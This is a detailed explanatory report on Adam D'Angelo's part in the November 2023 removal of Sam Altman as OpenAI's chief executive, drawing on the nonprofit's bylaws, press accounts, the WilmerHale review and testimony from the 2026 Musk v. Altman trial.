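# Adam D'Angelo's part in the November 2023 firing of Sam Altman

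## The board, the vote and the public statement

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its board had removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors had voted for the removal: Adam D'Angelo, who then ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board. Fortune (2023) reported that by 20 November more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought both men back. Altman returned on 22 November. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

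D'Angelo went to school with Mark Zuckerberg, studied computer science at the California Institute of Technology and became Facebook's first chief technology officer. He left Facebook in 2008 and founded Quora the next year with Charlie Cheever, another former Facebook engineer. In 2012 he put $20 million of his own money into the company. *Adam D’Angelo*, a short biography from the Hertz Foundation, puts Quora's audience at over 400 million visitors a month. He joined OpenAI's board in 2018. In December 2022, eleven months before the vote, Quora launched Poe, which gives users access to many companies' chatbots. In November 2026 D'Angelo handed the chief executive's job at Quora to John Peacock and became executive chair.

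D'Angelo is still an OpenAI director. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him among the independent directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit's current name, and Inside Philanthropy describes him as its longest-serving board member. The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning AI systems with human interests, to the board, and it announced no departures at the time.

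### Who could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as shareholders of an ordinary company can. Fortune (2023) reviewed a chart of the corporate structure from late 2022, which showed that the nonprofit held all the governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* recounts that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars without getting a board seat.

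Six directors controlled a company reportedly valued at $80 billion. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were independent directors. On the day of the firing, OpenAI said that its board had a majority of independent directors and that they held no equity in the company. Three of the four directors who remained after the vote were independent, compared with three of the original six.

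The rules for removing people stood in the nonprofit's bylaws. A set that took effect in January 2016 is public in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charitable trusts. Under these bylaws the directors act in two capacities. As the board, they run the organisation and appoint and dismiss its officers, including the chief executive. The same people are also the nonprofit's only "members", a position loosely comparable to that of shareholders, and in that capacity they elect and remove directors. The procedures differ:

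| Decision | Who takes it | At a meeting | By written consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a director | The directors, acting as members | A majority of those present, after notice to all | Signatures from a majority of all members, without notice |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The directors, acting as the board | A majority of those present, after notice to all | Signatures from every director |

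Directors can act by written consent, which means signing a resolution instead of holding a formal meeting. Calling a meeting required notifying every director at least 48 hours ahead by telephone or electronic message, or four days ahead by post. The bylaws let directors remove someone from the board, or from an office, with or without cause.

These rules allowed a surprise removal, but only in a certain order. The four directors could not begin by dismissing Altman as chief executive by written consent, because he and Brockman were also directors and would have had to sign. The four could, however, use their written consent as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. As the only remaining directors, they could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. This sequence is inferred from the rules, and the four may have acted differently. It would help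 explain why Brockman had to leave the board even though the directors wanted him to keep his job.

The 2016 text may also differ from the bylaws in force in November 2023. It capped the board at seven, but the board had nine members in early 2023. It also made the president the chief executive, but by 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive. OpenAI had evidently amended the bylaws or stopped following them, and any amendments could have changed the removal rules. Still, there is some support for the simple majority in an analysis of OpenAI's later governance documents by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Elon Musk in 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of that analysis, a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief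 executive until October 2025. Since then, dismissal has required the votes of two thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors.

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws did not bar a director with outside business interests from voting on an officer's removal. Their detailed provisions on interested directors covered contracts between OpenAI and either a director or a company in which the director had a stake or a post. Directors also had to comply with any conflict-of-interest policy OpenAI adopted.

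### The votes needed

Removing Altman required a majority of the six-member board, or four votes. Altman had no reason to vote himself out, and Brockman resigned in protest within hours of the announcement, so it is safe to count both as opponents. The other four directors, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner, therefore all had to agree, and any one of them could have stopped the removal by refusing to sign.

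In theory, three votes could have carried the motion if Altman and Brockman had stayed away from the meeting, because the bylaws require only a quorum of four directors and a majority of those present. But both would have received notice, and it is hard to see why they would have missed the meeting.

The motion would have failed without D'Angelo's vote, but the same was true of each of the other three votes for it. His vote alone therefore does not show that he led the effort. A leader would have done more, such as raising the matter, collecting evidence, persuading doubtful colleagues or drafting the resolution. Sutskever did some of this work when he set out his criticisms of Altman in a 52-page memo for the independent directors.

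Whether D'Angelo's vote was necessary also depended on who else was on the board. Three directors had left earlier in 2023: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. On a board of nine, removal would have taken five votes, so the four directors who voted to remove Altman would have needed one of these three. If exactly one had joined them, the motion would have passed five to four, and D'Angelo's vote would still have been necessary. If two had joined, it would have passed six to three, and he could have voted the other way without changing the result. It is not known how any of the three would have voted. Their departures lowered the threshold from five votes to four and meant that all the directors other than Altman and Brockman had to agree to the removal.

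### The announcement of 17 November

OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. The board added that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. It gave no example of a false or incomplete statement and named no subject on which it believed Altman had misled it.

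Altman lost his job as chief executive and his seat on the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive, and the board said it would search for a permanent successor. In a separate statement, the directors thanked Altman for helping to found and build the company, and tied their decision to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

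Unlike Altman, Brockman was not fired, but the board removed him as both chairman and director. OpenAI announced that he would step down as chairman and stay in his role, reporting to the chief executive. This was easy to misread because OpenAI did not mention that he had also lost his board seat. Readers could infer that only from another paragraph, which listed the directors as Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Brockman turned down the offer to stay, posting on X that evening that "based on today's news, I quit" (Gizmodo, 2023).

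OpenAI published no vote tally, resolution or minutes with the announcement. The closest thing to a record of the vote is a document that surfaced during the 2026 trial. All four directors signed it on 16 November, the day before the announcement, according to The Verge Today (2026), a site that carries a copy of an article by the technology outlet The Verge. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the episode from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also dates the vote to 16 November. If the document was a written consent of the kind the bylaws provide for, the directors voted by signing it. A signed resolution would show who agreed and when, but not who proposed the removal or why each director signed.

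### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence about D'Angelo's part comes from official statements, press accounts and sworn testimony. The official statements are good evidence of what the board decided and how it chose to explain the decision, but they were issued on behalf of the directors jointly and reveal little about what any one of them thought. The first news reports relied heavily on these statements. For example, O'Brien (2023), writing for the Associated Press the morning after the firing, gave the board's wording as the reason for it.

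Reporters then went to people inside and around the company, many of whom would speak only anonymously. One anonymous investor told Fortune that OpenAI's backers had not been told about the developments. Such accounts can be accurate, but readers cannot tell what the speakers saw first-hand or stood to gain. The accounts also came out while Altman's return was still being negotiated. On 20 November, Fortune relayed a New York Times report that Sutskever had worried about Altman bringing technology to market too quickly, without enough thought for the risks. Former directors who later testified under oath instead emphasized what they called a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

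That testimony comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $44 million and left its board in 2018. He first sued in February 2024 and took the case to federal court that August. Fortune (2026) summarises his complaint as alleging that Altman and others had turned the charity he paid for into a moneymaking business behind his back. OpenAI (2026) told the court that four of Musk's original 26 claims remained for trial against its side: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. The firing came up because Altman's honesty was at issue, though the lawsuit was not about the firing. Musk's lawyers spent considerable time on Altman's honesty with other witnesses, and when they began their cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so."

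The jurors heard evidence from former directors including Toner and McCauley. Sutskever had given a deposition, which is testimony under oath before trial, in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains the full questions and answers. Such testimony is better evidence than an unnamed source's account because witnesses under oath risk a perjury charge if they lie, and opposing lawyers can press them on weak points. But the witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier or more, had their own conduct to defend, and were answering questions that lawyers had framed for a dispute about something else. Sutskever's financial ties to the parties are also relevant. One commenter on the transcript was struck that he did not know who was paying his lawyers and assumed it was OpenAI.

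The trial ended on 18 May 2026 with a verdict for Altman and OpenAI. The jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations had run out. It did not decide whether the four directors had been right to remove Altman.

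## What D'Angelo did before, during and after the vote

D'Angelo voted to remove Altman and was active in the negotiations that followed. He probably also asked for the material that became the Sutskever memo. There is much less reason to think that he started the effort to remove him.

Almost everything known about D'Angelo's conduct comes from other people. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, went through thousands of pages of evidence from *Musk v. Altman* that became public that January. Heath names depositions by Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, but none by D'Angelo.

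### Who started it

Sutskever wanted Altman gone long before D'Angelo asked him for anything. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, he said he had been considering removing Altman for "at least a year". He would not call this planning, because the idea was not feasible at first. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. By the time he wrote the memo, he thought Altman should be fired. At the trial in May 2026, he added that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

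Toner also traces the firing to Sutskever. In a video deposition played for the jury, she said that it began when Sutskever reached out for a conversation and expressed serious concerns about Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He probably approached Toner first. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever how often he had dealt with Toner in 2023 before their conversation about Altman's management problems. "Not too frequently," he replied, and he did not dispute that the conversation took place. Eddy did not ask him about a similar first conversation with D'Angelo.

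An email written two days after the firing, published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), also supports this. In it, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss" over a variety of issues. Scott was not on the board and offered this only as Microsoft's best understanding, but he wrote it long before anyone was preparing for a lawsuit.

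Keach Hagey's March 2025 article in the Wall Street Journal, taken from her book about Altman, is the most detailed press account of the firing. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which summarises the book, the other directors told Sutskever they had worried that he was a spy sent to test their loyalty. They would hardly have feared this if they had recruited him. Their suspicion was reasonable, since Toner had published an article criticising OpenAI in October 2023, and Sutskever testified that he had discussed her future on the board with Altman and had, "at least at one point", supported her leaving. Sutskever said he had not spoken to Hagey for her article. Under oath he confirmed its report that he had been waiting for the board to change, but denied having expected OpenAI's employees to cheer the firing.

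Murati is the other person who might have started the internal conversation about Altman. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that, by some accounts, she more or less did so and passed screenshots to Sutskever. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. She also referred to Murati's "conversations with us", so Murati must have spoken to at least some directors herself. Field does not report which ones, and none of the testimony Field describes places D'Angelo in a private conversation with Murati before the vote.

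Toner's remark implies that the directors already had concerns, and D'Angelo had raised some of them. In her deposition, quoted by Heath, she said that he became more engaged after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022. Founders and investors later asked him about OpenAI's startup fund at a dinner. D'Angelo emailed the board to find out how the fund worked, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned it. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner also objected when Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board, and Altman dropped the idea.

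All this was ordinary oversight, and none of it was a proposal to dismiss Altman. But Sutskever was bringing his complaints to a director who already had questions of his own. D'Angelo helped create the distrust that made a removal possible, though as far as the testimony shows, Sutskever was the first to argue for one.

### The request for screenshots

Within a few minutes, Sutskever gave differing accounts of who had asked him for the memo. He first told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that "the independent board members" had asked him to prepare it. When Molo asked which of them, he answered that it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo". He could not remember when this happened or exactly what D'Angelo had said, but thought D'Angelo had asked something like whether he had screenshots. When Molo then asked what had led to the request, Sutskever said that "either Adam or the three of them together"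 had asked him to collect supporting screenshots, and that he did not remember which.

D'Angelo is among the people asking in every version, but Sutskever was unsure whether he asked alone or together with Toner and McCauley. D'Angelo showed more initiative if he alone got a colleague to turn his complaints into a written case than if he was one of three directors asking an obvious follow-up question. Sutskever's "most likely" is some evidence that D'Angelo asked alone, but it rests only on Sutskever's memory of a brief exchange, and he retreated from it almost at once.

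It is also unclear how much D'Angelo asked for. Sutskever spoke of a request to prepare the document, but also of a request for screenshots, which would have been much less than a 52-page memo. The memo's length and argument may have been Sutskever's own idea.

Sutskever had already discussed the subject with the independent directors, and had told them that Altman lied and set executives against one another, before anyone asked for screenshots. The request therefore moved the effort forward but cannot have started it. D'Angelo's purpose is harder to judge. He may have wanted proof to justify a decision he had already made, or he may have been undecided and wanted to know whether the accusations were true. If the directors did suspect Sutskever of testing their loyalty, screenshots would also have helped them decide whether to trust him.

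Sutskever sent the finished memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. He used a form of disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent a separate memo criticising Brockman. He recalled that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

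The memo listed people the directors might want to speak to. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had spoken to them, and said he had not discussed doing so with the other directors. His testimony contains no sign that D'Angelo checked the material after asking for it, though D'Angelo could have done so without telling him.

### The vote and the calls

According to Futurism's summary of Hagey's book, the four directors voted on a video call on 16 November. This is consistent with the document they signed that day, since they could have signed it after the call. Neither Field nor Futurism reports who proposed the motion or spoke for it.

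Brockman gave his and Altman's version in a post on X. It said that Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday evening, asking to talk at noon on Friday. When Altman joined the video call, the whole board was there except Brockman. Sutskever told Altman that he was being fired and that the announcement would go out very soon. Sutskever then sent Brockman a link to a second call, on which Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat.

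D'Angelo was therefore on the call with Altman, but Brockman does not report him saying anything. This is only weak evidence that D'Angelo kept quiet, because Brockman was not on that call and described it in a few sentences. Sutskever's role as spokesman also does not prove that he led the removal. He had pressed for it, but he may have been the one to speak because he was the only one of the four who worked with Altman and Brockman every day.

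Reporters have generally described people other than D'Angelo as leading the firing. The Star writes that Sutskever "helped orchestrate" it, and Fortune (2024) calls Toner "one of the ringleaders". Their choice of names may partly reflect who has spoken in public. Lawyers' questions can also skew the account. When Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters", Eddy then asked how often Toner and McCauley had come to meetings in person. She did not ask this about D'Angelo, who was still on her client's board.

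### The negotiations over Altman's return

D'Angelo's role is clearer after the firing, when he dealt with both the other directors and Altman. The first idea to come up that weekend was a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed it on about Saturday 18 November and that Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and they then spoke to Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He remembered Toner as the most supportive and said that "none were unsupportive", which would include D'Angelo. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

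By Sunday, talks about Altman's return had stalled over the role and makeup of the board, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported for Bloomberg. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, which Field quotes, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it would not work and that they needed to prepare for "plan b".

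"Configuration" presumably meant a list of who would sit on the board if Altman returned. If so, D'Angelo was trying to persuade his fellow directors to accept a compromise while hearing from Altman and Nadella what they would accept. Altman was on the other side of the negotiation and may have misread what D'Angelo wanted. But he was writing privately to an ally and had little reason to invent the contact.

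The attempt failed that night. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Murati told Altman that things looked "directionally very bad". The directors wanted someone other than her as the new chief executive at once, and had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Altman asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

The directors had reason to consider someone other than Murati. According to Toner, Murati had told them that she did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the firing. She had also tried to rehire Altman and, when he asked, told him that D'Angelo knew this. It is not known who suggested Shear or whether D'Angelo argued for him. D'Angelo may have backed Shear only after Altman and Nadella had rejected his compromise, or the directors may never have seriously meant to take Altman back and were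 using the talks to gain time. The first explanation fits Altman's text better, since a director playing for time would not have needed to win over his own colleagues.

The crisis continued after Shear's appointment. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) said he looked forward to getting to know Shear, and announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday Sutskever signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. He later testified that he had changed his mind because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Of the four remaining directors, only D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were still holding out. Under a simple-majority rule, at least two of them would have had to agree to any settlement.

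### Why D'Angelo kept his seat

The settlement took shape on Tuesday 21 November, in a text thread between Altman and three Microsoft executives: Nadella, Scott and the company's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire, a technology news site, describes the version of the thread that came out at the 2026 trial. The four discussed possible directors, and by evening Altman was proposing a three-person board of D'Angelo, technology executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept the plan, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this". At the end of the month Altman and Taylor told OpenAI's staff that the three would form the new initial board, with Taylor as chair.

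D'Angelo most likely kept his seat as part of a bargain. Altman needed the old directors to agree to his return, and they had reason to want one of them to stay and keep watch on him. The makeup of the new board fits this explanation, because a board of only Taylor and Summers would have given the departing directors little assurance. Altman had suggested Taylor as a director earlier in 2023, and McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about him. D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor at that time. As McCauley remembered it, Taylor had raised the problem himself, mentioning that he had known Altman for many years and had many connections to him.

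This would explain why someone from the old board stayed, but not why it was D'Angelo. He may have been the easiest of the four for both sides to accept. He had been talking to Altman and Nadella over the weekend. Sutskever had delivered the news of the firing and then publicly reversed himself. Toner, by Sutskever's account, had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Nadella objected to two other candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI, but GeekWire reports no objection to D'Angelo.

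D'Angelo's experience may also have been a reason to keep him on the board. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Zilis told Musk in April 2018 that D'Angelo was in line for the board seat Musk had given up. By November 2023 he had been a director for about five years. Taylor and Summers were new to the board, so he was the only one of the three who had served during the events that led to the firing.

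It seems unlikely that D'Angelo changed sides and kept his seat as a reward. Altman had proposed in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board, and he rejected D'Angelo's compromise on the Sunday night, hours before the board turned to Shear. Altman's later praise could suggest a reward. On 30 November Altman (2023) wrote on X that D'Angelo had always been open about the potential conflict of interest over Quora and Poe, had recused himself when appropriate, and had offered to leave the board if the other directors thought it necessary. He also wrote that Quora was a large customer of OpenAI. But by then Altman needed the new board to look sound, so the post is poor evidence of why he had accepted D'Angelo nine days earlier.

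The new board's special committee, made up of Taylor and Summers but not D'Angelo, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Altman rejoined the board in 2024, and Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein. Of the three directors named in the settlement, only Taylor and D'Angelo were still on the board when the case came to trial.

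## What the candor charge meant and what is known of D'Angelo's reasons

The four directors' complaint that Altman "was not consistently candid" concerned his dealings with the board, rather than with customers or the public. The word "consistently" implied repeated conduct. A chief executive can lack candor without lying, by leaving out something important. Such omissions matter most to independent directors, and OpenAI's depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the company.

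The board gave no examples, so outsiders had to guess what Altman had done. Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

### What the board did not accuse Altman of

The day after the firing, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Lightcap was not a director, so his account was secondhand. But according to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale's later investigation similarly found that the decision did not arise from concerns about the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

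Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive who replaced Murati, wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, though others had assumed that the directors thought he was developing AI too fast. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Toner also disputed speculation that a technological advance had frightened the directors. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about product safety and the pace of development as reasons for the firing.

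Some of the directors' examples did involve safety reviews. They complained that Altman had given them wrong or incomplete accounts of those reviews. A director could object to that while agreeing with him about how quickly OpenAI should release its models.

The charge did not rest on a single proven lie. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors had discussed among themselves a pattern of behavior, with "no one single cause". She had said in 2024 that the board took so long to act because Altman could offer an innocuous-sounding explanation whenever the directors raised a concern. She said these explanations became harder to believe as they accumulated.

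That is a reasonable way to judge someone, since several doubtful incidents are stronger evidence than one if they come from independent sources. But once directors distrust a chief executive, they may read ordinary confusion as deceit, and each new incident then seems to confirm the earlier ones.

### The incidents and Altman's replies

Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in 2024. At the trial she added that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The example shows an omission rather than a false statement. It also suggests that the directors had tolerated being poorly informed for at least a year before they acted.

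D'Angelo's questions revealed that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in young companies. OpenAI's investors therefore stood to receive none of its profits, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund. If true, his reply answers a suspicion that he was enriching himself, but it does not explain why the directors had not known who owned the fund.

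The most specific allegation concerns the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. Both incidents come from Keach Hagey's account in the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. If that account is right, the first incident is stronger evidence of a lack of candor than the ChatGPT launch, because Altman made a specific, checkable statement that was wrong, though it does not show whether he knew it was wrong.

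The last incident came in autumn 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She said the directors were by then "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker in December 2023 that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board. In March 2024 Altman told reporters that he could have handled his dealings with a former director "with more grace and care", and apologised.

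When Altman testified in May 2026, he answered the charge as a whole by saying there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). Asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government.

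This denial is compatible with the board's public statement, since Altman could have kept the directors badly informed without meaning to mislead them, but it contradicts what two of the directors said later. Toner accused him of "in some cases outright lying to the board". McCauley testified to a "pattern of lying" that employees had begun to copy, as Lopatto (2026) reported. Both accusations went further than the board's statement, and proving them would require evidence of what Altman knew when he spoke.

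### The Sutskever memo and GPT-4 Turbo

Sutskever's 52-page memo was the directors' main written evidence. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He then gave examples, many with screenshots. One section dealt with what Sutskever called "subtle retaliation" by Altman after Murati gave him critical feedback.

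Another section, titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", concerned the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. According to the section, Altman had told Murati that the legal department did not think the model needed to go through the DSB, when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's senior lawyer, had said no such thing.

All the screenshots in this section came from Murati. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but later realised his knowledge was second-hand. He still thought such knowledge could be useful, but called it "an invitation for further investigation".

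A director who received this in autumn 2023 had fairly good evidence that something was wrong. Murati had heard Altman's account herself and had also asked Kwon, and she later testified that the two men's accounts were "not the same thing", according to *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026). The director could reasonably conclude that Altman had given Murati, his chief technology officer, an inaccurate account of legal advice, and that she no longer took his word on such things. The incident also resembled the earlier one over the GPT-4 enhancements, which Toner had discovered separately.

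However, neither Murati nor Sutskever is known to have heard what Kwon told Altman. Kwon might have given Altman a looser answer than he gave Murati, or Altman might have misunderstood him. Before calling Altman's account a lie, a careful director would have needed to ask Kwon what he had said, which would have taken one conversation, and then ask Altman about the discrepancy. Asking Altman would have alerted him, and Sutskever feared that he would then shut the discussions down. But that fear does not explain why Sutskever never approached Kwon or the other people named in the memo. He testified that it "didn't occur to me".

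Murati made sure that GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB, so the disputed advice did not lead OpenAI to skip the review. The incident is evidence about Altman's honesty with a colleague, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI released an unsafe model.

Other parts of the memo were weaker. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that Brockman had "essentially" been fired from the payments company Stripe, and he did not ask Brockman about it. A large share of the memo's many examples depended on Murati being right, so they were not separate confirmations.

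Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of some incidents. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. A director weighing this account had to consider that Sutskever might have a grievance. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that he had threatened to quit after Altman promoted Pachocki.

The memo looks more reliable now than it should have at the time. Under oath, Murati said that she did not believe Altman had told her the truth about the legal advice. She also said that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She described her criticism as "completely management related". Her testimony confirms that Sutskever had not invented or badly distorted her complaints,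 but it is not independent evidence that they were true, since she was their source.

The directors may have had other sources. Time and the Washington Post both reported in December 2023 that senior OpenAI leaders had taken concerns about Altman to the board. Neither report establishes how many leaders besides Murati and Sutskever did so.

### D'Angelo's own reasons

D'Angelo adopted the board's stated reason when he voted with the others. His vote does not show which incidents persuaded him, or whether he had reasons the board left out. He does not appear to have explained his vote in public or given testimony.

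The first detailed press reports help explain why Toner and Sutskever turned against Altman, but not why D'Angelo did. On 21 November 2023 the New York Times described Altman's quarrel with Toner over her paper. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI executives had discussed her in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. The executives were worried about the company's links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI.

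Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker in December 2023 that Altman had approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, some felt that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. Duhigg attributed this account to an unnamed person familiar with the board's discussions, who said that Altman played directors off against each other "by lying about what other people thought". Duhigg did not identify D'Angelo as one of the directors who felt misrepresented.

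On 9 December the New York Times reported that Altman had falsely told others on the board that McCauley wanted Toner gone. He probably didn't say this to McCauley or Toner, which leaves Brockman, D'Angelo and Sutskever. D'Angelo may therefore have heard the claim from Altman and later learned that McCauley denied it. That would have given him direct evidence against Altman, independent of Murati's screenshots. But this is an inference, and Altman may have told only Sutskever.

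Hagey's March 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal drew on insiders and gave much more detail. In DeepLearning.AI's summary, which does not mention D'Angelo, Murati, Toner and Sutskever began documenting Altman's conduct. In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), "some OpenAI board members", whom Semafor does not name, saw memos by Sutskever and others as proof that Altman could not be trusted with such a consequential role. That view would explain why a director might treat ordinary evasiveness as grounds for dismissal at OpenAI, but there is no basis for attributing it to D'Angelo in particular.

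The most direct statement about D'Angelo's reasons comes from Toner, who said in 2024 that "all four of us who fired him" had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Toner took part in the directors' discussions, so she would have known what D'Angelo said there but not what he kept to himself. After the failed removal, she also had an interest in presenting the four as united. D'Angelo is not known to have contradicted her, although a sitting director has good reasons to avoid such a public argument.

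His conduct before the vote fits her account. He had asked how the Startup Fund worked and found that the board lacked a basic fact about it. Later he probably asked Sutskever for screenshots, which would help a director check whether Altman had told people different things. D'Angelo therefore probably voted to fire Altman at least partly because he had lost trust in him. The Startup Fund is the incident most clearly connected to D'Angelo, but nobody has reported how much weight he gave it. Distrust does not rule out a second motive, such as a commercial one.

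### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale began its review in December 2023. Its lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024 but did not publish the report.

According to the summary, a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman led to the firing, and the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. This supports the view that the candor charge was the directors' real reason, but it does not establish that the charge was true. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled the board about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or the safety reviews.

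WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The two findings are consistent, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when his conduct doesn't require it. The review left open whether the directors' decision was wise.

The firm was more critical of the process. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. With a fuller inquiry, they could have asked Altman and Kwon for their versions of the GPT-4 Turbo incident before deciding.

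Taylor told reporters that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The written summary does not contain those words. Its closest finding is that the directors believed the removal would ease internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. Both statements count somewhat against the idea that D'Angelo had a hidden purpose, but they cover the old board as a whole, and the summary does not assess him separately.

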